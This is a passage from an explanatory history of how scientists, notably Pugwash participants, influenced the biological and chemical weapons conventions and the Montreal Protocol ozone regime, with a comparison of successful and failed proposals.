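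Officials regarded germ weapons as unpredictable, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Nixon could also expect some credit from opponents of the Vietnam War. Scientists also argued that it was not in the United States' interest to develop a cheap weapon of mass destruction that poorer countries could copy. The study group's founders had reached nearly the same conclusion in 1964. But American officials could have worked it out for themselves, and Laird's support made the policy much easier to adopt.

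Meselson's influence is clearest on toxins, which are poisons that living organisms produce, such as ricin from the castor bean. Nixon's announcement left unclear whether they counted as chemical or biological weapons. In January, Meselson (1970) argued in *What Policy for Toxins?* that the United States would lose nothing important by treating them as biological weapons. Nixon did so in February. Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* says that he made this choice because of Meselson alone. That is probably too strong, since government agencies were reviewing toxins at the same time, but the timing and substance of the decision are consistent with Meselson's influence.

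### A treaty without inspectors

The Soviet Union at first insisted on a single treaty for biological and chemical weapons. It accepted a separate biological treaty in March 1971, and in August the two superpowers presented identical drafts. These left out two important parts of the British text: a ban on using biological weapons and a procedure for the UN Secretary-General to investigate alleged use. According to headlines in the CBW Events list, Britain refused to sponsor the new draft and then tried to improve it.

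States began signing the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972. NTI, an American non-profit concerned with weapons of mass destruction, calls it the first disarmament treaty to ban an entire class of weapons. Members must not make or keep biological agents or toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. A member that suspects another of cheating can consult that member or complain to the UN Security Council. Any of the Council's five permanent members, which then included the Soviet Union, can veto an investigation. The convention created no inspectorate and did not require members to declare their laboratories.

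There were technical reasons for this. Equipment for making vaccines can also grow microbes for weapons, and the two kinds of plant look alike from outside. Inspectors can sometimes check a chemical plant by comparing the materials that enter it with the products that leave, but this doesn't work for bacteria because they multiply. A government could hand over nearly all its stock and grow more from a vial.

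Technical difficulty does not fully explain the omission, because governments did not wait for the results of the inspection research. In February 1971 Pugwash brought 25 specialists from nine countries to Geneva, along with three from the WHO, to discuss a monitoring system based on SIPRI's work. By then the negotiating governments were already deciding to leave out serious verification. Perry Robinson writes that the superpowers accepted this for quite different reasons, but he does not say what they were. The United States had already given up its biological weapons and did not think a country that cheated would gain much. The Soviet Union had long resisted foreign inspectors and soon had something to hide.

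### The Soviet programme and the scientists behind it

Soon after signing the convention, the Soviet government greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. It created Biopreparat, ostensibly a civilian organisation for drugs and vaccines, which employed tens of thousands of people at its height. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who became vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, had helped persuade Leonid Brezhnev's government that genetic engineering could produce new weapons. Viktor Zhdanov, the virologist who in 1958 had proposed eradicating smallpox worldwide, chaired the council that coordinated the research.

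Soviet biologists also had a professional motive. Their field had fallen far behind under Stalin and Khrushchev, when the state backed Trofim Lysenko's campaign against genetics, and military money could help it recover. Ovchinnikov and Meselson shared much of the same scientific knowledge but wanted opposite policies, so in Haas's terms they did not belong to the same epistemic community. Soviet leaders chose to take advice from the scientists who offered them weapons.

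In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, which Meselson at first found plausible. In 1992 he led a team to the city and showed that the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. That year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had run a biological weapons programme, which years of scientific contact had not exposed.

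Inspectors might have done better, since British and American specialists who visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991 found strong signs of offensive work. But they knew where to look because Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, had defected to Britain in 1989.

### Trying to add verification later

Members of the convention agreed during the 1980s to exchange information voluntarily. In 1994 they set up a group to draft measures for a legally binding agreement. The group's mandate, quoted by Dando and Whitby (2025), refers to "possible verification measures", so verification was still not a settled aim. Negotiations on a protocol ran from 1995 to 2001 and produced a long draft that included declarations and visits. A new Pugwash study group met regularly with the diplomats. The George W. Bush administration rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that the measures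 would not catch cheats and would put defence research and company secrets at risk.

Verification returned to the agenda in 2022, when a review conference created a working group on strengthening the convention. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided, later said this had broken a 21-year deadlock, according to a United Nations transcript. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) lists compliance and verification as one of seven subjects.

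The group works by consensus, and by the end of its ninth session in August 2026 delegates had provisionally agreed on about 93.5% of the report. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes what remained unsettled. Iran and Russia had objected to how the draft was developing at recent sessions, and the United States questioned a reference to legally binding measures. Delegates accepted compromise wording for most of the topics that future verification talks might cover. They also disagreed about trade in biological materials. Some importing countries wanted to be able to challenge export refusals, while exporters wanted to keep that decision for themselves. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) also highlights this dispute.

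The last session opens on 7 December 2026 and lasts five days, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*. Bencini warned that the whole process could implode if the session fails. Even if it succeeds, on verification it would only create another working group, whose recommendations members could still refuse. Dando and Whitby expect that effective verification will eventually need declarations, visits and inspections similar to those for chemical weapons.

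### Factory visits and the chemical talks

The 1972 convention obliged its members to keep negotiating on chemical weapons. Two years later Pugwash revived its study group for that purpose. The group met 25 times between 1974 and 1992, and 312 people from 38 countries took part.

The group's early research looked for ways to show that a civilian factory was not making weapons. One scheme tracked phosphorus, which nerve agents contain. Suppose a pesticide plant buys 1,000 tonnes of phosphorus in a year, and its products and waste account for 990. The missing ten tonnes might have gone into nerve agents, or the plant's measurements might be wrong by 1%. At a large plant, accounts alone could not show which explanation was right, so inspectors would also need to visit.

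Companies worried that inspectors would learn their production secrets. The study group approached firms such as Shell and Bayer and arranged trial visits to facilities in West Germany (1977), the United States (1978), Sweden (1979), Switzerland (1982) and East Germany (1987). Planning a visit probably mattered as much as the visit, because managers had to decide what they could show and what they needed to protect. By the mid-1980s the group was also in touch with chemical manufacturers' associations in the United States, Switzerland and Japan. Governments later ran their own trial inspections, and the group helped compare the results.

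For years there was no treaty for this work to contribute to. In April 1982 the Pugwash newsletter reported that the prospects for one had "receded further than ever". The United States had accused the Soviet Union of complicity in chemical attacks in South-East Asia and Afghanistan, and had decided to produce new chemical weapons. Most participants in the Pugwash discussions thought the published evidence for the accusations was far too thin.

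Serious negotiations on a chemical weapons ban began in 1984. UN investigators confirmed that Iraq was using mustard gas against Iran, and in 1987 the Soviet Union, under Mikhail Gorbachev, accepted mandatory inspections. In 1991 the United States gave up its demand to keep some chemical weapons and the right to retaliate with them. As governments became more interested, more diplomats and their advisers attended the Pugwash workshops. The first workshop, in 1974, had 24 participants, and one in January 1988 had 66. By the time negotiators agreed on a text in 1992, members of national delegations outnumbered academics at the workshops.

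### How thiodiglycol entered the control lists

Thiodiglycol is an industrial solvent used in textiles and a raw material for many ordinary products. It is also a starting material for mustard gas, and Iraq had been buying it on the world market. Negotiators could not ignore it, but banning it would have harmed legitimate trade.

The study group and SIPRI examined thiodiglycol as a test case, holding two meetings in Geneva in 1990. Researchers worked out who normally made and used the chemical around the world. They then compared the draft treaty's approaches, under which inspectors could either follow the chemical through the supply chain to check that nobody diverted it or visit plants to check that nobody was turning it into weapons. Perry Robinson says the study had "concrete influence" on this choice and on the treaty's control schedules, the lists that determine how closely inspectors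 watch each chemical.

The convention puts thiodiglycol in Schedule 2, for chemicals that pose a significant risk but have some legitimate uses. Governments must declare any plant that handles more than one tonne in a year, and plants that handle more than ten tonnes are subject to routine inspection. These rules let textile firms keep buying the solvent while making it harder for a government to collect large amounts unnoticed.

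The two conventions handle suspicion very differently:

| | Biological, 1972 | Chemical, 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Use in war | No explicit ban; the Geneva Protocol covers it | Explicit ban, including retaliation |
| Civilian industry | No compulsory declarations | Compulsory declarations and routine inspections |
| Suspected cheating | Complaint to the Security Council, subject to a veto | Short-notice inspection unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it |
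| Permanent organisation | None | An agency with its own inspectors in The Hague |

Scientists had developed inspection methods for both treaties. The chemical negotiators had an easier task, because large plants and bulk ingredients are easier to check than microbes, and companies had already seen what an inspection involved. But the decisive change was political. The Soviet Union, which had refused inspections in 1971, accepted them in 1987. By then, the negotiators could draw on ten years of factory visits.

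### Provisions that reflect the scientists' work

A treaty article can resemble an earlier proposal without being based on it. In 1963 two Czechoslovak scientists, Ivan Málek and Karel Raska, proposed an international scientific staff to advise on helping victims of a biological attack. Article VII of the biological convention promises assistance to a member endangered by a breach. But The Trench's *Meaning of Emergency Assistance* (2018) traces the article to the British working paper of 1968, and there is no evidence that its drafters had the earlier proposal in mind. The table lists the other likely cases.

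| Provision | Earlier work | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|
| Biological, Article I: covers toxins however they are made | Meselson's paper of January 1970 | Strong. Nixon adopted the policy within weeks, and the United States helped to write the article |
| Biological, preamble: praises the Geneva Protocol | Humphrey's talk with Hope-Jones | Good for the British draft, weaker for the final text, which the superpowers rewrote |
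| Biological, Article IX: requires talks on chemical weapons | SIPRI's case against separation | Uncertain. Several governments had the same objection |
| Chemical, industry inspections | Trial visits from 1977 | Fairly good. Negotiators copied the method, but governments ran their own trials |
| Chemical, Schedule 2: lists thiodiglycol | Joint study with SIPRI | Direct, but it depends on Perry Robinson's word |

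### Four functions of Pugwash

Perry Robinson divides Pugwash's work on these weapons into four functions. He considers the most valuable to be *contact*, meaning meetings between well-informed people and policymakers. He doubts that the biological convention would have come about without the contacts that Meselson, Humphrey, Kaplan and others had with Kissinger and Mulley. The letters from 1969 support him on the contacts but do not show that the scientists needed Pugwash to make them, since Meselson had already worked for the US arms control agency and was at the same university as Kissinger.

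The study groups also gave these contacts continuity. Diplomats changed posts every few years, while Kaplan helped steer the work from 1959 until the late 1990s. This continuity probably mattered more for the chemical treaty than for the biological one, because the chemical treaty took over two decades to negotiate.

Pugwash took on research that governments appeared to be neglecting, though governments were sometimes doing more than it seemed. A paper in the State Department's *Documents on Arms Control and Nonproliferation, 1973–1976* shows that American agencies were studying how to verify a chemical ban, including through national supervisory committees, before the chemical study group first met. The US arms control agency had also paid for the phosphorus scheme. On this subject, the study group was often testing and spreading official ideas, work that a government could reproduce more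 easily than the group's access to foreign companies.

Pugwash was most cautious about communicating with the public, which it often left to SIPRI and later to the Harvard Sussex Program, a joint university project on chemical and biological weapons.

Perry Robinson argues that other organisations performed some of these functions but only Pugwash sustained all four. He finds it "hard to imagine" that such long and close work with negotiators had no influence on the chemical convention, a reasonable but modest inference. The continuity did not last, and Pugwash's *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (2026) describes the August session in Geneva as its programme's first return to a meeting of either convention in a decade.

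## Writing scientific measures and regular review into the ozone treaties

The governments that negotiated the 1987 Montreal Protocol planned for it to be revised. They limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and agreed to have experts review the evidence at least every four years. After a review, the parties can tighten many of the limits by a decision that binds them all without further ratification. By contrast, members of the Biological Weapons Convention have tried since the 1990s to add verification, and each attempt has depended on states reaching a new agreement.

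Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule. A thin layer of it in the stratosphere absorbs most of the ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon that companies used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and to clean electronics. They do not burn, are not very toxic, and last long enough to drift up into the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms, which react with ozone in two steps:

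- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The first step destroys an ozone molecule, and the second releases the chlorine atom, which can then react again. One atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules before some other reaction removes it.

### From a theory to national bans

In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the air, but he assumed they were harmless. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out what would happen to the CFCs and published the chlorine theory in *Nature* in June 1974. According to Haas's *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), the theory received little publicity until the American Chemical Society met that September.

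DuPont, an American company with nearly a quarter of the world's CFC capacity, promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat, and asked Congress to wait two or three years for that research. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a study of DuPont's strategy, explains that consumers did not wait for the results. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a maker of household products, announced that it would give up CFC propellants, and other large firms followed. The United States banned most aerosol uses in 1978. Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps, while the European Community capped production capacity and required a 30% cut in aerosol use.

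Then the scientific case seemed to weaken. The US National Academy of Sciences had predicted that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer, but in reports from 1982 and 1983 it lowered that estimate to 2% to 4%. DuPont stopped funding research on substitutes after spending about $70 million on it, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005). Meanwhile, CFC sales for refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam more than made up for the lost aerosol market.

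International talks began under the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). One group of countries wanted everyone to ban CFC aerosols, and the European Community wanted everyone to cap production capacity. Each side was proposing what it had already done at home. They settled for the Vienna Convention of March 1985, in which states promised to cooperate on research but accepted no limits on CFCs. They also agreed to keep negotiating toward a protocol, though they did not yet know what it would require.

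### Signing before the cause was known

Two months later Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their research station had fallen by a third or more. Nobody had predicted this, and existing models showed small losses building up over many decades. Researchers disagreed about whether chlorine or natural changes in the atmosphere had caused the "hole".

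An international assessment that was already under way gave the negotiators firmer evidence. NASA organised it with the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), UNEP and other agencies, and about 150 scientists contributed. In three volumes published in 1986, they reported that atmospheric concentrations of the two main CFCs had almost doubled in ten years. They estimated that emissions at the 1980 rate would eventually reduce average global ozone by about 9%.

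That June two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, began their own review using similar models and assumptions. They found that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. In September DuPont announced that it would support an international limit.

The United States proposed a freeze followed by cuts of up to 95%, but the European Community at first wanted little more than a freeze. In April 1987 UNEP brought modellers together to test the same control options in their different models, and the results were similar enough that delegates found them harder to dismiss. It also helped that Britain left the group drafting the Community's position, which was made up of the past, present and next chairs of the European environment ministers. Haas notes that without Britain, the three could support stricter controls.

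Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the protocol on 16 September 1987. They agreed to freeze production and consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels and then halve them by the end of the century. They also agreed to a freeze on halons, bromine compounds used in fire extinguishers. Developing countries that used little of these chemicals had ten extra years to comply.

The 50% cut was a compromise and did not correspond to any scientific threshold. Officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said that chlorine would keep accumulating unless CFC production fell by 85%. As a simplified example, if natural processes destroy 10 units of a CFC a year and industry releases 67, releases must fall by 57 units, or 85%, just to stop the total in the atmosphere from rising. After a 50% cut, the total would still grow by 23.5 units a year.

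Better evidence arrived within months of the signing:

| Question | September 1987 | March 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Are CFCs accumulating in the atmosphere? | Yes, from direct measurements | Yes |
| Can chlorine destroy ozone? | Yes, from laboratory work | Yes, with measurements from inside the hole |
| Did chlorine cause the Antarctic hole? | Disputed | Yes, on strong evidence |
| Has ozone declined elsewhere? | Uncertain | Yes, by 1.7% to 3% in the northern hemisphere and up to 6% in winter |

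The Antarctic evidence came from American research aircraft that flew into the hole in August and September 1987. During a flight on the day of the signing, ozone fell sharply where chlorine monoxide (the ClO in the reactions above) rose. The northern figures came from the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists that included McFarland. Less than a week after the panel published its findings, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

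### How the protocol counts chemicals

Countries relied on different CFCs, which destroy different amounts of ozone per tonne. The negotiators therefore assigned each substance an ozone-depleting potential, which is the ozone that a tonne of it destroys divided by the ozone that a tonne of CFC-11 destroys. The potential depends on how much of the substance reaches the stratosphere and how much chlorine or bromine it carries. Halon-1301 has a potential of 10 because it contains bromine, which destroys ozone much more efficiently than chlorine.

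The weights are in Annex A of the *Montreal Protocol*. Governments multiply the tonnage of each chemical by its weight and add up the results. Suppose a country used 100 tonnes of CFC-11 (weight 1.0) and 50 tonnes of CFC-113 (weight 0.8) in 1986. Its baseline is (100 × 1.0) + (50 × 0.8) = 140 weighted tonnes, so a 50% cut leaves it 70. It can use them in any mix:

| Choice | CFC-11 (tonnes) | CFC-113 (tonnes) | Weighted total |
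|---|---|---|---|
| Halve both | 50 | 25 | 50 + 20 = 70 |
| Keep all the CFC-113 | 30 | 50 | 30 + 40 = 70 |
| Give up CFC-113 | 70 | 0 | 70 + 0 = 70 |
| Give up CFC-11 | 0 | 87.5 | 0 + 70 = 70 |

This flexibility made a limit on CFC-113 easier for Japan to accept. Japanese electronics firms depended on this chemical as a solvent, and Japan could make deeper cuts in other CFCs instead. Halons are in a separate group, so a country cannot use more of them by cutting CFCs.

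The weights are scientific estimates with legal force, and the parties can revise them. In 1995 they lowered the weight of the pesticide methyl bromide from 0.7 to 0.6, as recorded in the Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*. After that, 100 tonnes counted as 60 weighted tonnes instead of 70.

### Expert panels and binding adjustments

Article 6 of the protocol requires the parties to review their controls at least every four years with the help of expert panels, of which there are now three. One assesses the atmosphere and another the effects of ultraviolet radiation. The third, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, examines substitutes and their costs, and many of its members have worked in the industries concerned. WMO's *Ozone Assessment Panel Meeting* (2026) explains that the scientific panel's chairs also alert the parties to new problems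 as they arise.

Under Article 2 of the Montreal Protocol, the parties can use these reviews to adjust the weights or the limits for chemicals the treaty already covers. They must try to reach consensus but can vote if they fail. An adjustment binds every party, including any that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the official notice. Controlling a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

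The parties used both methods in London in June 1990. They adjusted the CFC limits to require a complete phase-out by 2000, and the change took effect on 7 March 1991, according to FCDO's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1991). They also adopted an amendment to control more chemicals and create a fund for developing countries. The amendment took effect on 10 August 1992, seventeen months after the adjustments, according to FCDO's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993).

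A later adjustment to the limits on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) shows how a panel's advice becomes a rule. Companies had adopted HCFCs as substitutes because most of their chlorine never reaches the stratosphere. The 1987 protocol did not limit them, although scientists warned in 1988 that the most common one might soon be unacceptable. By the 1990s the parties had set limits, but developing countries could increase their use of HCFCs until 2015 and did not have to stop using them until 2040.

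The scientific panel's 2006 assessment listed an earlier HCFC phase-out among the options for speeding up the recovery of the ozone layer. The parties then asked the technology panel to study possible measures. By the spring of 2007 governments had submitted six rival proposals, which the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, compared in *HCFC Phase Out* (2007). One came from the United States, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated its effect on HCFC use and emissions in *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2007).

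Developing countries were using more HCFCs every year, so a later baseline would allow them a higher limit. Argentina and Brazil suggested 2010, while other proposals went as late as 2015. In September 2007 the parties chose the average of 2009 and 2010, with a freeze in 2013 (Ozone Secretariat, *Decision XIX/6*). They also brought the phase-out for developing countries forward from 2040 to 2030, apart from a small allowance for servicing old equipment. The adjustment took effect in May 2008.

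The experts had supplied the options and estimated their effects, and the governments had bargained over the dates. HCFCs are also greenhouse gases, which gave the governments a second reason to act. In 2016 the parties applied the same method to a climate problem by agreeing to reduce hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), substitutes that warm the climate but contain no chlorine. The parties can adjust the global warming potentials assigned to these chemicals under the same procedure (Ozone Secretariat, *The Kigali Amendment (2016)*, 2016).

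### Experts, framing and diplomacy

Haas thinks an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and concerned policymakers had a primary role in the CFC controls. After more than 35 interviews, he concluded that its members persuaded individual officials and gained control of some of the channels through which governments made decisions. Their influence on the United States and DuPont mattered most, because other governments and firms then had to respond to both.

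One weakness of this account is the membership list. *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a chart based on Haas's work, includes scientists such as Rowland, Molina and Farman, but also John Negroponte and Richard Benedick, the American diplomats responsible for the negotiations. If the officials who pushed for a treaty count as members, their success automatically counts as the community's.

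Britain may be a better test of Haas's theory. Farman's group had discovered the ozone hole, yet the British government resisted deep cuts throughout the 1987 negotiations. A review group of British scientists reported in 1987 and again in 1988, and that autumn Margaret Thatcher's government began to support stronger controls. The timing fits the theory, but the leading British producer, ICI, was by then developing substitutes.

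Litfin gives more weight to framing. In *Ozone Discourses* (1994) she argues that EPA staff shifted attention from predicted ozone loss to the build-up of chlorine. Predictions of ozone loss had changed several times, but nobody doubted that chlorine would increase if emissions continued. The EPA's figure of 85% came from this framing. DuPont's scientists used much the same science but recommended only holding production at existing levels, and that difference is good evidence for Litfin's argument.

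She also thinks the ozone hole mattered more than the negotiators admitted. They officially left it out of their calculations because its cause was unproven, but it made precaution easier to justify. Maxwell and Briscoe agree that it prompted political action before scientists had proven its cause.

In *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991), Benedick, the chief American negotiator, credits close cooperation between scientists and diplomats, American leadership, and Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, who pressed governments to act before they had proof. The book helps explain why the treaty text includes features such as weighted limits and regular reviews, though as a participant Benedick was likely to value diplomacy highly. He also acknowledged pressure from Congress. When Senator John Chafee asked him at a hearing in May 1987 whether pending Senate bills had helped in the negotiations, he said they had.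 Those bills would have restricted CFCs in the United States and blocked some imports from countries without similar controls.

Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental policy, emphasises organised assessment in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003). Before 1986 governments could cite whichever national study suited them. The international assessment narrowed the claims a delegation could make without embarrassment. After 1987 the technology panels brought in engineers from companies that used CFCs, who identified replacements sooner than most people expected. The parties could then adopt stricter limits, which gave more companies a reason to look for replacements. Parson's account is the most convincing explanation of why the protocol became stricter so quickly, but it explains less well why the United States wanted such large cuts in 1986.

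### Why DuPont changed its position

Some of the answer may be commercial. Maxwell and Briscoe point out that CFC prices had not risen in real terms for more than a decade, and DuPont was giving large customers substantial discounts. The company expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. Only a few big firms had the skills and capital to make the substitutes, but customers would not pay those prices while CFCs were available. An international limit on CFCs would create a market for them. Unlike the American aerosol ban, it would also bind DuPont's European competitors.

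DuPont's managers maintained that they had simply followed the science. The timing partly supports them, since the company changed its policy after its scientists' review in 1986 and again after the Ozone Trends Panel reported in 1988. But Steed believed that strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted, and DuPont knew in 1988 that the panel's findings would bring stricter rules. Science and profit are hard to separate as motives because the scientific findings made regulation likely.

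DuPont did not get everything it wanted, either. Congress taxed the extra profits from scarce CFCs, and in 1990 it limited HCFCs. Instead of buying a chemical replacement for CFC-113, many electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning or to manufacturing methods that needed no cleaning.

Falkner argues that corporate investment decisions determined how far governments could go between 1988 and 1995. For example, DuPont invested in both HCFCs and HFCs, while ICI moved more decisively into HFCs. European governments other than France then campaigned for an early HCFC phase-out, while the United States, which had demanded the deepest CFC cuts, became more cautious. Corporate investment explains this reversal better than any difference in scientific advice.

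The United States also had a straightforward national interest in a treaty. American officials calculated in 1987 that preventing skin cancers would be worth far more than the cost of replacing CFCs. But they could make that calculation only because scientists had estimated how much ozone would disappear and how much extra radiation would reach the ground. Substitutes and profits help explain why an agreement was affordable, but not why anyone wanted to replace a cheap and useful chemical.

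### Results and the 2026 assessment

Every UN member state has joined the protocol. The parties have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that levels of these substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third since around 2000, relative to the levels before the ozone hole appeared. It also repeats the 2022 assessment's projection that, under current policies, ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

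The size of the hole in any one year is a poor guide to this trend. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years. NOAA (2026), the US ocean and atmosphere agency, attributes its size to unusually strong winds around Antarctica. NOAA scientists estimate that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 levels, and they still expect the ozone layer to recover later this century.

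The scientific panel met in Geneva in July to finish its latest assessment. The executive summary is already out, and NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) lists the full report for release at the end of the year. Hundreds of experts contributed to the assessment, which covers ozone, the chemicals that destroy it, and what would happen to the stratosphere if governments sprayed reflective particles into it to try to cool the planet.

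Scientists can also check the parties' reports against atmospheric measurements. In 2018 researchers found that CFC-11 emissions were rising although countries had reported almost no production. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions later fell. A similar gap between reports and measurements now exists for HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas. In November 2026 the parties asked the scientific panel for more analysis and encouraged countries to share data, but they could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations in regions that have few.

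A harder problem is the protocol's exemption for chemicals that factories use as raw materials, or feedstocks. Governments accepted it because they assumed that only about 0.5% of the amount produced would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues challenge that assumption in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (2026). Feedstock emissions and space debris could together delay recovery by up to a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). The parties discussed feedstocks in November 2025 but postponed a decision (IISD, *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025*, 2025).

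Governments also control which questions the panels study. In July 2026 Lesotho proposed asking the panels for more information on nitrous oxide, which it called the last ozone-depleting substance outside the protocol. Lesotho withdrew the proposal immediately, but delegates still argued about it, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on environmental negotiations.

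## How much of the outcome the scientists caused

Scientists argued for each of these limits first, but governments may have adopted them for reasons of their own. The scientists' counterfactual influence is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if they had not been involved. Without them there might have been no treaty, a later treaty, or a treaty with different rules, and each of these possibilities needs its own evidence. Meselson, for example, probably changed how the United States classified toxins, but Nixon might well have given up germ weapons without him.

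The table compares the main proposals by the furthest stage each reached. It includes two that failed, one on international control of atomic energy and one on missiles with several warheads.

| Proposal | Furthest stage | What states adopted | Who wanted it, and why | Evidence of scientists' influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International ownership of dangerous atomic plants (1946) | Negotiating mandate | Nothing | United States, which would keep its bombs until controls worked | Strong for the American plan |
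| End to tests that spread fallout (1950s) | Adopted text, 1963 | Ban on tests in the air, in space and under water | United States and Britain, which could check it and still test underground | Good for official experts and the fallout campaign, weak for Pugwash |
| Sealed seismic stations, or black boxes (1962) | Negotiating mandate, 1963 | Nothing in 1963; a similar network in 1996 | Soviet Union, which wanted few foreign inspectors | Good for the talks that winter, weak for either treaty |
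| Limits on missile defence (1964) | Adopted text, 1972 | Two sites each, with up to 100 interceptors per site | Soviet Union, which feared American technology; United States, where Congress would not pay for more | Good for the debate in Congress, weak for the Soviet decision |
| Ban on multiple warheads (late 1960s) | Negotiating mandate, 1970 | Limits on launchers, not warheads | Neither side, on terms the other could accept | None visible |
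| Toxins treated as biological weapons (1970) | Adopted text, 1972 | Ban covers toxins however they are made | United States, which expected to lose little | Strong |
| Inspection of biological laboratories (1964 onwards) | Draft text, 2001 | Nothing | Sweden, which paid for early trials; the United States rejected the later draft | Good for the research, weak for the draft |
| Inspection of chemical plants (1974 onwards) | Adopted text, 1993 | Declarations, routine inspections and control lists | United States, to catch cheats; Soviet Union from 1987, under Gorbachev | Fairly good for the method, mostly from one participant |
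| Cuts in CFCs (1974 onwards) | Adopted text, 1987 | A 50% cut, expert reviews and binding adjustments | United States, which expected to prevent skin cancers at low cost | Strong for the need to act, uncertain for the size of the cut |

Every proposal that became treaty text had the support of at least one powerful government with its own reason to want it. The scientists may still have been necessary, because some of those reasons, such as preventing skin cancers, came from their research.

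The evidence that scientists influenced the outcome is generally stronger for particular rules than for the decision to have a treaty. Leaders have many motives for signing, so the effect of a scientist's advice is hard to isolate. They may care much less about how a treaty defines a toxin or lists a solvent, so a specialist with a workable answer can settle the point.

### Two failures

In January 1946 the United Nations set up a commission to propose ways of removing atomic weapons from national arsenals. Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, sought help preparing the American position from a group of advisers led by David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, supplied much of their reasoning.

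The advisers doubted that inspectors could police a ban while each country ran its own uranium mines and enrichment plants, because the same plants could supply power stations or bombs. They proposed that an international authority own the mines and run the dangerous plants. Inspectors would then not have to work out what a national enrichment plant was for, because any such plant would be a breach.

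President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan. Baruch added penalties that no member of the Security Council could veto, and the United States would keep its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union, which was secretly building a bomb, wanted states to ban and destroy atomic weapons first and discuss controls afterwards. In December ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and the Security Council never adopted it.

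The American advisers met most of the conditions that scholars associate with expert influence. Hiroshima had left officials unsure what to do, and the advisers were united and could reach the people in charge before the terms of debate had settled. But they had no Soviet colleagues who could argue for the plan in Moscow. This supports the case for meetings like Pugwash, though Stalin wanted his own bomb and would probably have rejected the plan anyway.

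The dispute over multiple warheads is easier to compare with the success on missile defence, because the same governments discussed both in the same talks. By the late 1960s American engineers could put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target. Suppose States A and B each have 1,000 missiles in silos. With one warhead per missile, A cannot aim two warheads at every silo in B. With three per missile, it can do so using 667 missiles and keep 333 in reserve. Multiple warheads therefore give an advantage to the side that fires first, which was also the scientists' objection to missile defences.

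American scientists urged both governments to stop flight-testing missiles with multiple independently targeted warheads (MIRVs) before either had a reliable system. Each side could observe the other's tests, but satellites could count only silos, not the warheads inside them. In 1970 the United States proposed a ban on testing and deployment but insisted on on-site inspection, which the Soviet Union had long resisted. The Soviet Union proposed a ban on production and deployment that would have let it keep testing and catch up with the United States. The United States began deploying MIRVs that June.

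The 1972 agreement on offensive missiles limited launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. In 1974 Kissinger said he wished he had thought harder in 1969 and 1970 about where multiple warheads would lead, although he had attended the 1967 Moscow meeting where George Rathjens described them. The stability argument was evidently not enough by itself. Negotiators wrote it into a treaty on missile defence, where Congress had already limited what the Pentagon could build, but did not apply it to multiple warheads, where the United States had a lead to protect.

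### Why historians cannot settle the question

*Pugwash literature review* (Rubinson, 2019) lists the private meetings, the organisation's complicated structure and the lack of an institutional archive among the obstacles to research on Pugwash. Researchers have to rely on collections such as Joseph Rotblat's papers in Cambridge and the files of national academies. Many government records on nuclear weapons are still secret.

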